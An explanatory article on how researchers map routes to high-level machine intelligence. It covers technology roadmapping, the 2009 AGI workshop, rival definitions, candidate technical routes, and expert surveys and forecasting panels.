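# Mapping the paths to high-level machine intelligence: expert elicitation, backcasting and scenario trees

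## What a map of paths is, and how the first ones turned out

A map of the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shows the different routes by which artificial intelligence (AI) could come to do the work that people do. HLMI means AI that can do the tasks of human workers at least as well as they can, but researchers also use several rival definitions, and what belongs on the map depends on which one is used. Forecasters have mostly tried to estimate when HLMI will arrive, giving a date or a probability distribution over dates. People who draw maps want to know what has to happen first, in what order, and which early events would show that the world is on one route rather than another.

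People can agree on when high-level machine intelligence will arrive but disagree on how. Two forecasters might both name 2035, while one expects larger versions of present systems to be enough and the other expects a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has invented yet. They would fund different research and could draw opposite conclusions from the same news.

Anna's plan to open a café has all the parts of a map of paths. She wants to open by the summer and has applied for a bank loan. If she gets the loan, she will lease a shop; otherwise she will spend her savings on a second-hand van and sell coffee from that. The loan, the lease and the van are milestones, which are developments that anyone can recognise when they happen. One path goes from the loan to the lease to the opening, and another goes from the van to the opening. If Anna writes down the milestones and draws an arrow from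 each one to whatever it makes possible, she has a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows.

She can also attach numbers. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Anna puts the chance of getting the loan at 60%. She thinks she has an 80% chance of opening by summer if she gets it and a 30% chance if she doesn't, so her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Her brother gives the loan only a 20% chance. He thinks she has a 40% chance of opening by summer with the loan, because fitting out a shop takes too long, and a 65% chance without it, because a van is quick. His overall forecast is also 60% (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.60), so the totals don't show that they disagree. When the bank refuses the loan, Anna's forecast drops to 30% and her brother's rises to 65%.

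Disagreements like this don't show up in a survey that collects only dates, but a map can record them before the bank replies.

### Technology roadmapping

Researchers first tried to draw such a map for HLMI together at a workshop in 2009, using a method from industrial planning called technology roadmapping. A company or a whole industry uses this method to work out which technologies it must develop to meet an agreed need. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, divides the process into three phases.

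The preliminary phase determines whether to proceed at all. The participants must see a need for the roadmap, several groups with different perspectives must take part, and the people who will carry out the plan must lead the roadmapping. Someone must also define the scope. This phase can easily take six months for an industry, and Garcia and Bray say that without it "the roadmapping probably should not be done".

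In the second phase the participants build the roadmap. Garcia and Bray illustrate the steps with a fuel-efficient car. The participants agree on the product, then on its critical requirements and their targets, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. They name the areas of technology that could help, such as materials and engine controls. They turn each requirement into a "technology driver", a variable used to choose between competing technologies. To reach 80 miles per gallon, for example, the engine computer may have to adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which determines how fast its processor must run. They then list the technologies that could meet those targets, estimate how quickly each will mature, recommend which to pursue, and write the report. In the follow-up phase a much larger group criticises and validates the draft, the implementers turn it into projects,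 and everyone reviews it periodically.

The standard success story comes from computer chips. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes a Semiconductor Industry Association process that culminated in a 1992 workshop. Member companies competed on chip designs but cooperated on the underlying manufacturing technology. According to Garcia and Bray, the companies projected that chip features would shrink from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 microns in 2007, in three-year steps, and set up teams for 11 technical areas. The team for lithography, the process that prints the circuit pattern, compared x-rays, electron beams and ion projection against those targets.

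The engineers already knew what a chip was and how to make one, which helped a great deal. They could translate a target for feature size fairly directly into a target for each machine on the production line, while people mapping paths to machine intelligence had no comparable knowledge of what a mind is or how to build one.

### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to make a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for AI with the breadth of human intelligence. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, there were 13 participants, all of whom mainly researched human-level AI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) described the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The group took its endpoint from Nils Nilsson, an early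 leader of the field, who had proposed a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do for pay. That is close to HLMI as defined above.

Adams and colleagues found the rest of the roadmap harder. They understood a technology roadmap as usually showing one progression from a known start to a desired result, but they had neither an agreed start nor, at first, an agreed target. So before drawing any roads, they mapped the terrain, which they based on a child's mental growth. The vertical axis of their grid follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of individual ability: sensing and moving (birth to 2 years), representing things in memory, pictures and words (2 to 6), concrete logic and arithmetic (6 to adolescence), and reasoning about the hypothetical (adolescence onward). The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn from other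 people. It runs from internalised speech, through tasks a child can manage only with help, to the use of a culture's tools, such as books and calculators.

They placed seven "scenarios" on this grid, each a set of tasks in a specified environment. One was general video-game learning, in which a system must master games its developers have never seen, using only the screen, sound and controller. Another put a robot or a virtual agent in a preschool, among blocks and balls. A third followed the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, and used its ordinary examinations. In story and scene comprehension, a system would watch a film and retell it in words, or the reverse. In the school scenario, it would attend a real high-school class as an avatar on a large screen and have to keep pace with the human students. Testers could gauge its social conduct through surveys of those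 students and standard psychological measures. In the Wozniak test, a robot would have to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Steve Wozniak of Apple doubted a robot would ever do. Nilsson's employment test sat in the top corner of the grid as the destination.

Adams and colleagues deliberately drew no arrows between the seven. They explain that researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning tended to assume that a machine should learn to perceive and move before it learns to speak and infer, while researchers who worked with formal logic started with language and inference and turned to perception later. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp's programme. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, drawing on later accounts by Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers, describe the same difficulty more bluntly, saying that participants tended to advocate roadmaps that suited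 their own research. The organisers eventually compared human-level AI to a peak in a mountain range, with many ways up and no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest.

Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an attendee's report from the days after the meeting, suggests a deeper problem than rivalry: nobody knew how intelligence works, which pieces are essential, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques".

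The grid gave the group a rough ordering of milestones without forcing anyone to give up an engineering programme. But it assumed that what is hard for older children will also be hard for machines, and Adams and colleagues supply evidence against this themselves. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, yet Adams and colleagues judged that it lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. They would answer that Watson was a narrow system and that the grid is for general ones. That may be right, but the order of the milestones still depends on an analogy with children.

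### A training plan and a list of ingredients

Two later proposals came from small teams that did not have to reach agreement with rivals. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) offered a single, complete plan in the form of a simulated kindergarten. The Learner starts as a blank slate that receives one stream of bits and sends out another. A scripted program called the Teacher sets it tasks in text and gives a reward of 1 or −1. A second script, the Environment, is a text-only world of cells containing walls, water, apples and pears.

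The Learner first earns reward for repeating characters, then words, then for issuing commands such as "I move", and later only for commands that have the intended effect. The Teacher demonstrates that moving and moving again "is called move two times", and later gives the name "find an apple" to moving and looking until one appears. At higher levels the Teacher states a goal without explaining how to reach it. The Learner reads ordinary text, searches the Internet and meets human users only late in its training. Mikolov and colleagues wanted to score the Learner by the number of new tasks it masters in a fixed time, so that it could not score well by memorising examples.

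They had no concrete design for the Learner itself. They wanted a long-term memory that stores skills and a network that grows as it learns, and they doubted that useful structure would arise in a very large network of fixed size. They also did not want to follow the usual practice of training on a static set of examples.

Developers have built the general-purpose systems of the 2020s in nearly the opposite order. They start with pretraining, in which a very large network of fixed size learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous static collection of writing. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, comes afterwards. It often uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and this stage does look something like the scripted Teacher. The plan put bulk text near the end of training, but it turned out to work at the start. Mikolov and colleagues were more accurate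 about how people would use the finished machine. They expected people to program computers by describing what they want in ordinary language, and the machine to look up facts on the Internet as needed, both of which are now routine.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, drew on psychology to list what AI systems of the time lacked. The list includes intuitive physics (objects persist and are solid) and intuitive psychology (other people have goals and beliefs), which infants show early. Other items concern learning. People build causal models of the world, compose new ideas from familiar parts, and get better at learning from one task to the next. The remaining items concern how people use these models quickly, by combining slow planning with fast habits.

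Their main example was *Frostbite*, a 1983 video game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A learning program called the Deep Q-Network played it for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 96%, but still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the professional's average within 15 to 20 minutes of practice. Those two were not randomly chosen, and people bring a lifetime of experience to a new game. Lake and colleagues accept the second point and argue that a machine would need this prior knowledge too.

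They also considered the view that ordinary deep learning would acquire all this by itself, given enough data, computing power and rich enough tasks. They sympathised with that hope but were "not sure it is a realistic one". Pretraining closely resembles the approach they doubted, and it has produced systems that write software and prove theorems. They also said little about language, which they expected to build on the other ingredients, but developers started with language.

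This does not refute the list. Lake and colleagues said explicitly that they did not much mind whether a system has its ingredients built in or learns them, and a network that can follow a story about a mistaken belief may well have learned some intuitive psychology. Their point about efficiency also stands, since a large model is trained on vastly more text than any person could read. But the list does not show how one ingredient leads to another, so a reader in 2016 could not have used it to tell which ingredient would come next or what its arrival would make possible.

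### The case for a network

Gruetzemacher and Paradice reviewed these three efforts in 2019 and concluded that nobody had yet made a true map, by which they meant a directed graph. They argued that roadmapping had led the 2009 group to look for a single path when there were many. They recommended scenario planning techniques that produce a network with no limit on the number of scenarios. They preferred scenario network mapping, a workshop method that typically handles 30 to 50 scenarios, compared with two to eight for traditional methods. They also discussed fuzzy cognitive maps, which assign weights to the graph's arrows, and online platforms for questioning up to 500 experts. Their companion paper, *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, describes the intended result as a lattice of intersecting paths, with one layer for technologies and another for milestones.

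They argued in part that the old map was out of date. They calculated that advances in video-game playing called 43.75% of the 2009 map into question, and that advances in language models brought the total to "arguably" over 50%. In a footnote, they warn that it would be extreme to treat these numbers as realistic indicators of progress toward human-level AI, and equally extreme to dismiss them. The percentages measure area on the map, so video-game learning counts for a lot because its box spans every level of development, even though a system that plays some games well has not covered the whole box. Adams and colleagues had suggested a stricter standard, under which a system would have to perform well on tasks covering half of a long list of human competencies, in several scenarios, before its makers could claim very substantial progress.

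The evidence for this argument is weak. Gruetzemacher and Paradice write that the "best evidence" for the new techniques is the failure of the 2009 workshop. But that was a single meeting, and no second group worked on the same problem by another method, so we can't tell whether the method was bad, the fit was bad, or the choice of participants was unlucky. Roadmapping also allows more than one road. Garcia and Bray say that a roadmap identifies alternative "roads" to an objective, and that when risk is high an organisation may pursue several at once, with decision points for dropping the losers. The method does require agreement on the need and the scope before anyone starts drawing. The Knoxville group met one of the conditions, since the people making the roadmap would also do the work. But they had no agreed scope and came from a single specialism, so by Garcia and Bray's checklist they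 should probably have stopped in the first phase.

The workshop fell short of its organisers' hopes, but it is not clear that it failed in any other sense. In the companion paper, Gruetzemacher and Paradice judge the 2009 map a much better guide to progress than the forecasts had been, though they call the amount of true progress on it debatable.

A stronger version of their argument does not depend on the workshop. Roadmapping breaks a target for the product into targets for its parts, and nobody could do this for HLMI because nobody knew what the parts were. If the preconditions for roadmapping cannot be met, even a better-run exercise would have stalled at the same point. A network can include both sides of the disagreement, with one thread running from perception to language and another from language to perception. This seems a sound reason to prefer networks for a problem this poorly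 understood, but a much weaker reason to expect them to be right. When Gruetzemacher and Paradice made the proposal, they had tried their adapted method in a single development workshop with early-career researchers, and they noted that people seldom use such techniques to map the technical components of a technology.

A network also includes only the paths that its makers think of. Adams and colleagues explained their lack of arrows with two example orders, deep learning that begins with perception and logic that begins with language. The general-purpose systems of the 2020s followed neither order, because they used deep learning but began with language and added images and sound later. A lattice drawn in Knoxville could have included that path if one of the 13 had proposed it.

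Adding the missing paths to a map, and then judging which are likely, takes more than one technique. Each technique below is used to answer a different question.

| Technique | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Which combinations of the main uncertainties are consistent with one another? |
| Expert elicitation, including Delphi | What do people who know the field expect, and how sure are they? |
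| Causal graph | Which milestones enable which others, and which would give early warning? |
| Backcasting and scenario network mapping | What must happen before HLMI, and where do the routes join? |
| Scenario tree | How probable is each route, given the branches before it? |
| Conditional tree and value of information | Which near-term questions would change the forecast most? |
| Written scenarios | What would one path look like as a sequence of events? |

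## Choosing the endpoint and listing the routes

Anna's plan for a café includes a van only because she counts selling coffee from a van as opening a café. If she decides that a café must have tables, the van branch no longer leads to a café, and her chance of opening by summer falls from 60% to 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Her brother's forecast falls from 60% to 8% (0.2 × 0.4). The forecasts are now far apart, although neither Anna nor her brother has learned anything new about banks or vans. People who map paths to HLMI must likewise decide what counts as HLMI before they list any routes.

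### Four definitions

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) use the most demanding of the common definitions in their survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Under their definition, HLMI arrives once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

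Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had used a lower bar in a survey of 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because they expected "human-level intelligence" to provoke resistance and wanted to avoid labels tied to one camp. One expert still objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in.

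Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) defines HLMI by abilities rather than jobs, comparing the machine with an average adult on key cognitive measures. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a much higher standard of skill with its milestone of top-human-expert-dominating AI, which must be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

Three imaginary systems show how much the choice matters. The first works only through a computer and does most desk jobs about as well as a typical employee. The second has the same skills and also controls robots that do most manual jobs equally well. The third works only through a computer and is expensive to run, but it matches the best specialists in nearly every field.

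| Definition | Typical skill, desk only | Typical skill, desk and robots | Top skill, desk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply (Grace and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Most professions, typical human (Müller and Bostrom) | Depends on "most" | Yes | Depends on "most" |
| Average adult, key cognitive measures (Cremer and Whittlestone) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top experts, virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project) | No | No | Yes |

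The definitions cannot be ranked in a single order of difficulty. A system could outperform every expert at desk work and still fail Müller and Bostrom's test if enough professions require physical work. Real systems also have more uneven abilities than these hypothetical ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a test that divides human cognition into ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, with serious deficits in long-term memory. A system like that might beat specialists in one area while falling short of an average adult in another.

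Researchers can easily lose track of which definition they are using. Sarma and colleagues' summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. They later define it in Müller and Bostrom's words, then apply that definition to a result from Grace and colleagues' survey, whose respondents had read the stricter definition. The simplest protection is to write the full definition beside the endpoint on the map. The rival definitions can then be added as milestones, so that readers who care about a different threshold can find it.

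Cost should have its own milestone, because HLMI defined simply as matching human workers covers physical work but has no condition on cost. A machine may meet that definition some years before it is cheaper than the people it could replace.

### Existing, in use, or changing society

A second choice is which stage of a capability's development to use as the endpoint. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. It is deployed when people use it widely in products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

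Grace and colleagues asked about a point slightly earlier than the first stage. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and in their questions about individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. A milestone could therefore count as reached before anyone had built the system.

The gaps between stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms began adopting electricity. They also give reasons to expect shorter gaps for AI. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes two futures in which AI progress continues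 but society fares very differently. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms, while in the other, AI pushes them out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad.

A map has to end at one of these stages because each has its own milestones. A map of deployment would include robot factories, liability rules and retraining, but a laboratory could reach HLMI without any of them. The first stage is the natural endpoint for a map of technical routes. Its main drawback is that outsiders may not see it happen, and even the developer may struggle to confirm it by testing. Someone planning schools or pensions would do better to choose the third stage, though their map would have to cover much more law and economics.

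Some policymakers prefer to define the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to check. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a rough supplement, since the same amount of computation can produce systems of very different ability. Training computation would make a poor endpoint for a map of how AI abilities might develop, because it measures only an input.

### Where the map starts

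As of late 2026, AI systems do some work that previously took the best human specialists, and some that no specialist had managed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists several examples. AI systems have put forward a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-up. They have also proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They have translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and have found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Work at this level can still be very expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall, a task that costs $1 billion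 today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The same systems lack abilities that ordinary workers have. Developers typically freeze a model's parameters after training, so it does not keep learning from its work as a new employee would. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that present methods are not enough for AGI, by which they mean the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They list continual learning, a much larger working memory and reliable decisions in interactive environments among the abilities that are still missing. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, gave a similar assessment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese account in 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), he said that AGI may be only a few years away, but that models still fail on basic problems and cannot produce an original conjecture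 comparable to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

An outdated starting point can put milestones in the wrong order. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new home in 17 years and to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 22. A map based on those answers would have put wiring first, but AI systems were proving such theorems three years after the survey. The starting point can also change while people are making the map. Sarma and colleagues note that, as they were writing, four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days. The first node therefore needs a date, and the map's makers need to check the node again before they use the map.

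### The routes

A map drawn from this starting point needs at least seven named routes.

| Route | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Scaling current methods | More computing power, more data, and money for both |
| Current methods plus a missing ingredient | One or more advances such as continual learning |
| AI that automates AI research | Automated coding, good judgement about experiments, computing power to run them |
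| Societies of AI agents | Ways to divide work among many systems and combine the results |
| Brain-inspired designs | Knowledge of the principles by which the brain works |
| Whole brain emulation | A detailed recording of one brain, and computers able to run it |
| Evolutionary search | Vast computing power and a good measure of success |

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, describes what three broad pathways would require. In the "de novo" pathway, programmers devise the algorithms themselves. Eth thinks that enough progress in both computing hardware and AI research would be necessary and sufficient for this. In the neuromorphic pathway, researchers copy selected features of the brain, which requires hardware and neuroscience. In whole brain emulation, they scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run it on a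 computer.

Emulation needs less understanding of why the brain works than a neuromorphic design does, but far more detail. Eth argues that it also needs nanoscale neural probes, devices that could record activity inside the cells of a living brain in many places at once. Much of the brain's processing seems to happen within cells and synapses, and about 200 of the less common signalling chemicals play a part. Electron microscopes can show this structure but cannot record activity, because they destroy the tissue. MRI scanners leave the brain intact but miss the detail, and single-cell recording methods cover only a few cells at a time. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote an earlier roadmap for emulation, thought that automated destructive scanning combined with laboratory experiments could be enough, but Eth is "very doubtful".

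In Eth's analysis, all three pathways depend directly on hardware, so faster chips bring HLMI closer without showing which pathway will lead to it. The probes would help neuromorphic research as well as emulation, so a project that set out to emulate a brain might produce a neuromorphic system first.

Eth's de novo pathway covers almost everything that developers now do, so a current map has to divide it into narrower routes. Scaling is the simplest. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Three more years of tenfold growth would give developers the equivalent of a thousand times today's computing power. Data may be harder to find. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public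 text between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far artificial data can replace it.

Many researchers expect that something else is needed. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, and considers their tendency to forget old skills as they learn new ones "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build such agents, so he has a stake in this view. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is generally unimpressed by talk of limits to current methods, so it carries more weight that he makes an exception for two of them, continual learning and data efficiency.

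The AI Futures Project has the most detailed account of the third route. Its first milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. AI systems then improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until they match the best human researcher and can do all the research themselves. They then improve AI until it outperforms experts in other fields too. Sarma and colleagues describe the objection that current systems may be unable either to reach human level or to make the conceptual leap to designs that could. If so, this route would not work unless people made that breakthrough first.

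In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest a route that Eth did not consider, in which AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. In evolutionary search, an older route, a program generates many candidate algorithms, keeps the best and varies them, so nobody has to understand why the winner works. Eth expected this route to become more feasible as computers became more powerful, but worried that the results would be hard to predict.

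### Which routes people take seriously

Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing multiple answers. Respondents chose cognitive science most often (47.9%), followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from computational neuroscience (42.0% each), artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%). Developers later combined the last three approaches to build the systems of the 2020s. The published percentages do not show how many respondents chose all three, so it is unclear how many expected that combination.

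Support for emulation differed greatly between groups. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose it, compared with 46% of those from two conferences on AGI. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant difference between groups on this question. However, only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. Even if a tenth of such authors favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The conference group was larger, at 72, but its members had chosen to attend meetings on building general intelligence, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. A list of routes based on only one of these groups would have either left out emulation or treated it as a major route.

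Sources from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on the first four routes in the table. Sarma and colleagues divide technical opinion between people who expect scaling with small improvements to be enough and people who expect to need a new idea. Genewein and colleagues list scaling, new paradigms, groups of agents and self-improvement, as does Genewein (2026) in the shorter essay *What comes after AGI?* But these are pathways from AGI to superintelligence, so a map of routes to high-level machine intelligence can't simply copy them. For example, the route through groups of agents in Genewein and colleagues starts with agents already at human level. The route in Bratton and colleagues requires weaker agents to reach that level together, which is a bolder claim.

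Emulation is missing from both the RAND and the DeepMind lists. Genewein and colleagues mention uploading human brains only as something that even a superintelligence might be unable to do. Brain-inspired designs remain as one possible source of a new paradigm, and researchers use evolutionary search as a tool, for example to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. It makes sense to keep these three routes but give them little space. A working nanoscale probe, for instance, would be a good reason to look at emulation again.

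### Testing the list

Forecasters can divide probability among a list of routes only if the routes do not overlap, and the seven in the table do. Suppose a forecaster gives scaling 30%, a missing ingredient 40%, automated research 35% and everything else 10%. The total is 115% because the forecaster has counted futures in which automated researchers discover the missing ingredient twice. The forecaster can avoid this by asking separately what kind of system reaches HLMI and whether people or machines did the decisive research. A future in which AI discovers continual learning is then counted once. Müller and Bostrom's options overlapped much more, since neural networks, hardware and datasets can all be parts of one route. That did little harm in their survey, because they included the question partly to make people think about what HLMI involves before asking them for dates.

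The list also needs a branch for unknown routes. Müller and Bostrom offered "other method(s) currently completely unknown", and 32.5% of respondents ticked it, more than chose emulation or evolutionary methods. Another 17.8% ticked the option that no method will ever contribute, so a map should also allow for HLMI never arriving. The Knoxville group's two example orders left out the one that developers later followed, which suggests giving the "other" branch a substantial share of the probability, even though it has no milestones to discuss.

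Finally, an observer should be able to tell afterwards which route the world took. Emulation would be easy to identify, because someone would have had to scan a brain. Scaling and the missing ingredient are much harder to distinguish. People who believe in scaling already allow for small improvements to the algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues count continual learning as an evolution of current methods rather than a new paradigm. If a laboratory reached HLMI by adding continual learning to a larger model, both camps could claim to have been right. Companies also keep many of their techniques secret. Sarma and colleagues suggest checking whether the gains from training runs that cost $10 billion or more carry over to genuinely new tasks, but they admit that nobody yet has a reliable test for this.

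The mapmakers can reduce the problem by agreeing on a rule in advance. They might say that the missing-ingredient route has occurred if the first system to reach HLMI changes its own parameters as it works and falls below HLMI when its developers switch that ability off. Outsiders would need the developers' cooperation to test the second condition.

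## Asking experts

People who have listed the routes to HLMI still need probabilities for them, and few know enough about every route to supply their own. They usually turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from people who know a subject. They choose a panel, word the questions and summarise the answers, and some of the choices they make can move the summary estimate by decades.

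### The latest answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly every month since June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the institute, gives results from the eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026. The panel considered AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

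The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their median answers were an 80% chance and the year 2047.

The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held the median expert's views would therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens in about 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

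The panel also forecast time horizons, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a given rate of success. The evaluation group METR measures time horizons for software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours to that figure was more than four-fifths of the rise the experts had predicted for the end of the year.

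### Choosing the panel

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed a large number of researchers briefly rather than a few hundred at length. They collected addresses for 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded.

A low response rate does the most harm when people with strong opinions are the most likely to reply. Grace and colleagues offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They then compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Just 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI might arrive,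 so few were enthusiasts for the topic. That reduces the concern about bias, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought very hard about the question.

A high response rate can be a concern if people replied because they knew who was asking. That may have happened when Müller and Bostrom surveyed people at their own AGI conferences, where 65% replied, compared with about 10% of a Greek association of AI researchers.

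*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a repeatedly surveyed panel of the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

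This depth reduces participation. Of the 4,013 experts on the institute's full lists, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. Completions by experts fell 23% between the first survey and the second, but only 4% between the second and the third. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to bring these shares closer to those on the original list, and the main results hardly changed. But if the laboratory employees who declined know something that those who took part do not, weighting will not reveal it.

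The case for including superforecasters is that forecasting is a skill of its own. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe growing evidence that people who have forecast accurately tend to stay accurate. But this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the tournaments that identified superforecasters ranked forecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions. Nobody has a record of forecasting the arrival of HLMI. The choice of whom to ask has made less difference than one might expect. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less progress. Differences between the four kinds of expert were also small.

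A panel asked to map the paths to high-level machine intelligence needs people who know each route, while a panel asked only for a date can do without them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, none of the most-cited AI authors voted for whole brain emulation, so they would be a poor group to ask for its milestones. It makes sense to have specialists propose the milestones on their own route, then ask a mixed group, including some good forecasters, how likely those milestones are, so that each route's probability doesn't come only from people who have spent their careers on it.

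### Wording the questions

Grace and colleagues asked about the arrival of HLMI in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on a curve of probability over time, and a person with a settled opinion should produce the same curve either way.

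Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. One possible explanation is that people take the years on the form as a hint about what range is reasonable, so a form that mentions 40 years makes 40 years seem a normal answer. Combining both sets of answers gave the headline result of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

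A second comparison produced a much larger gap. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the date for the automation of all tasks. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, it is hard to see which occupations could be left once machines can do every task better and more cheaply.

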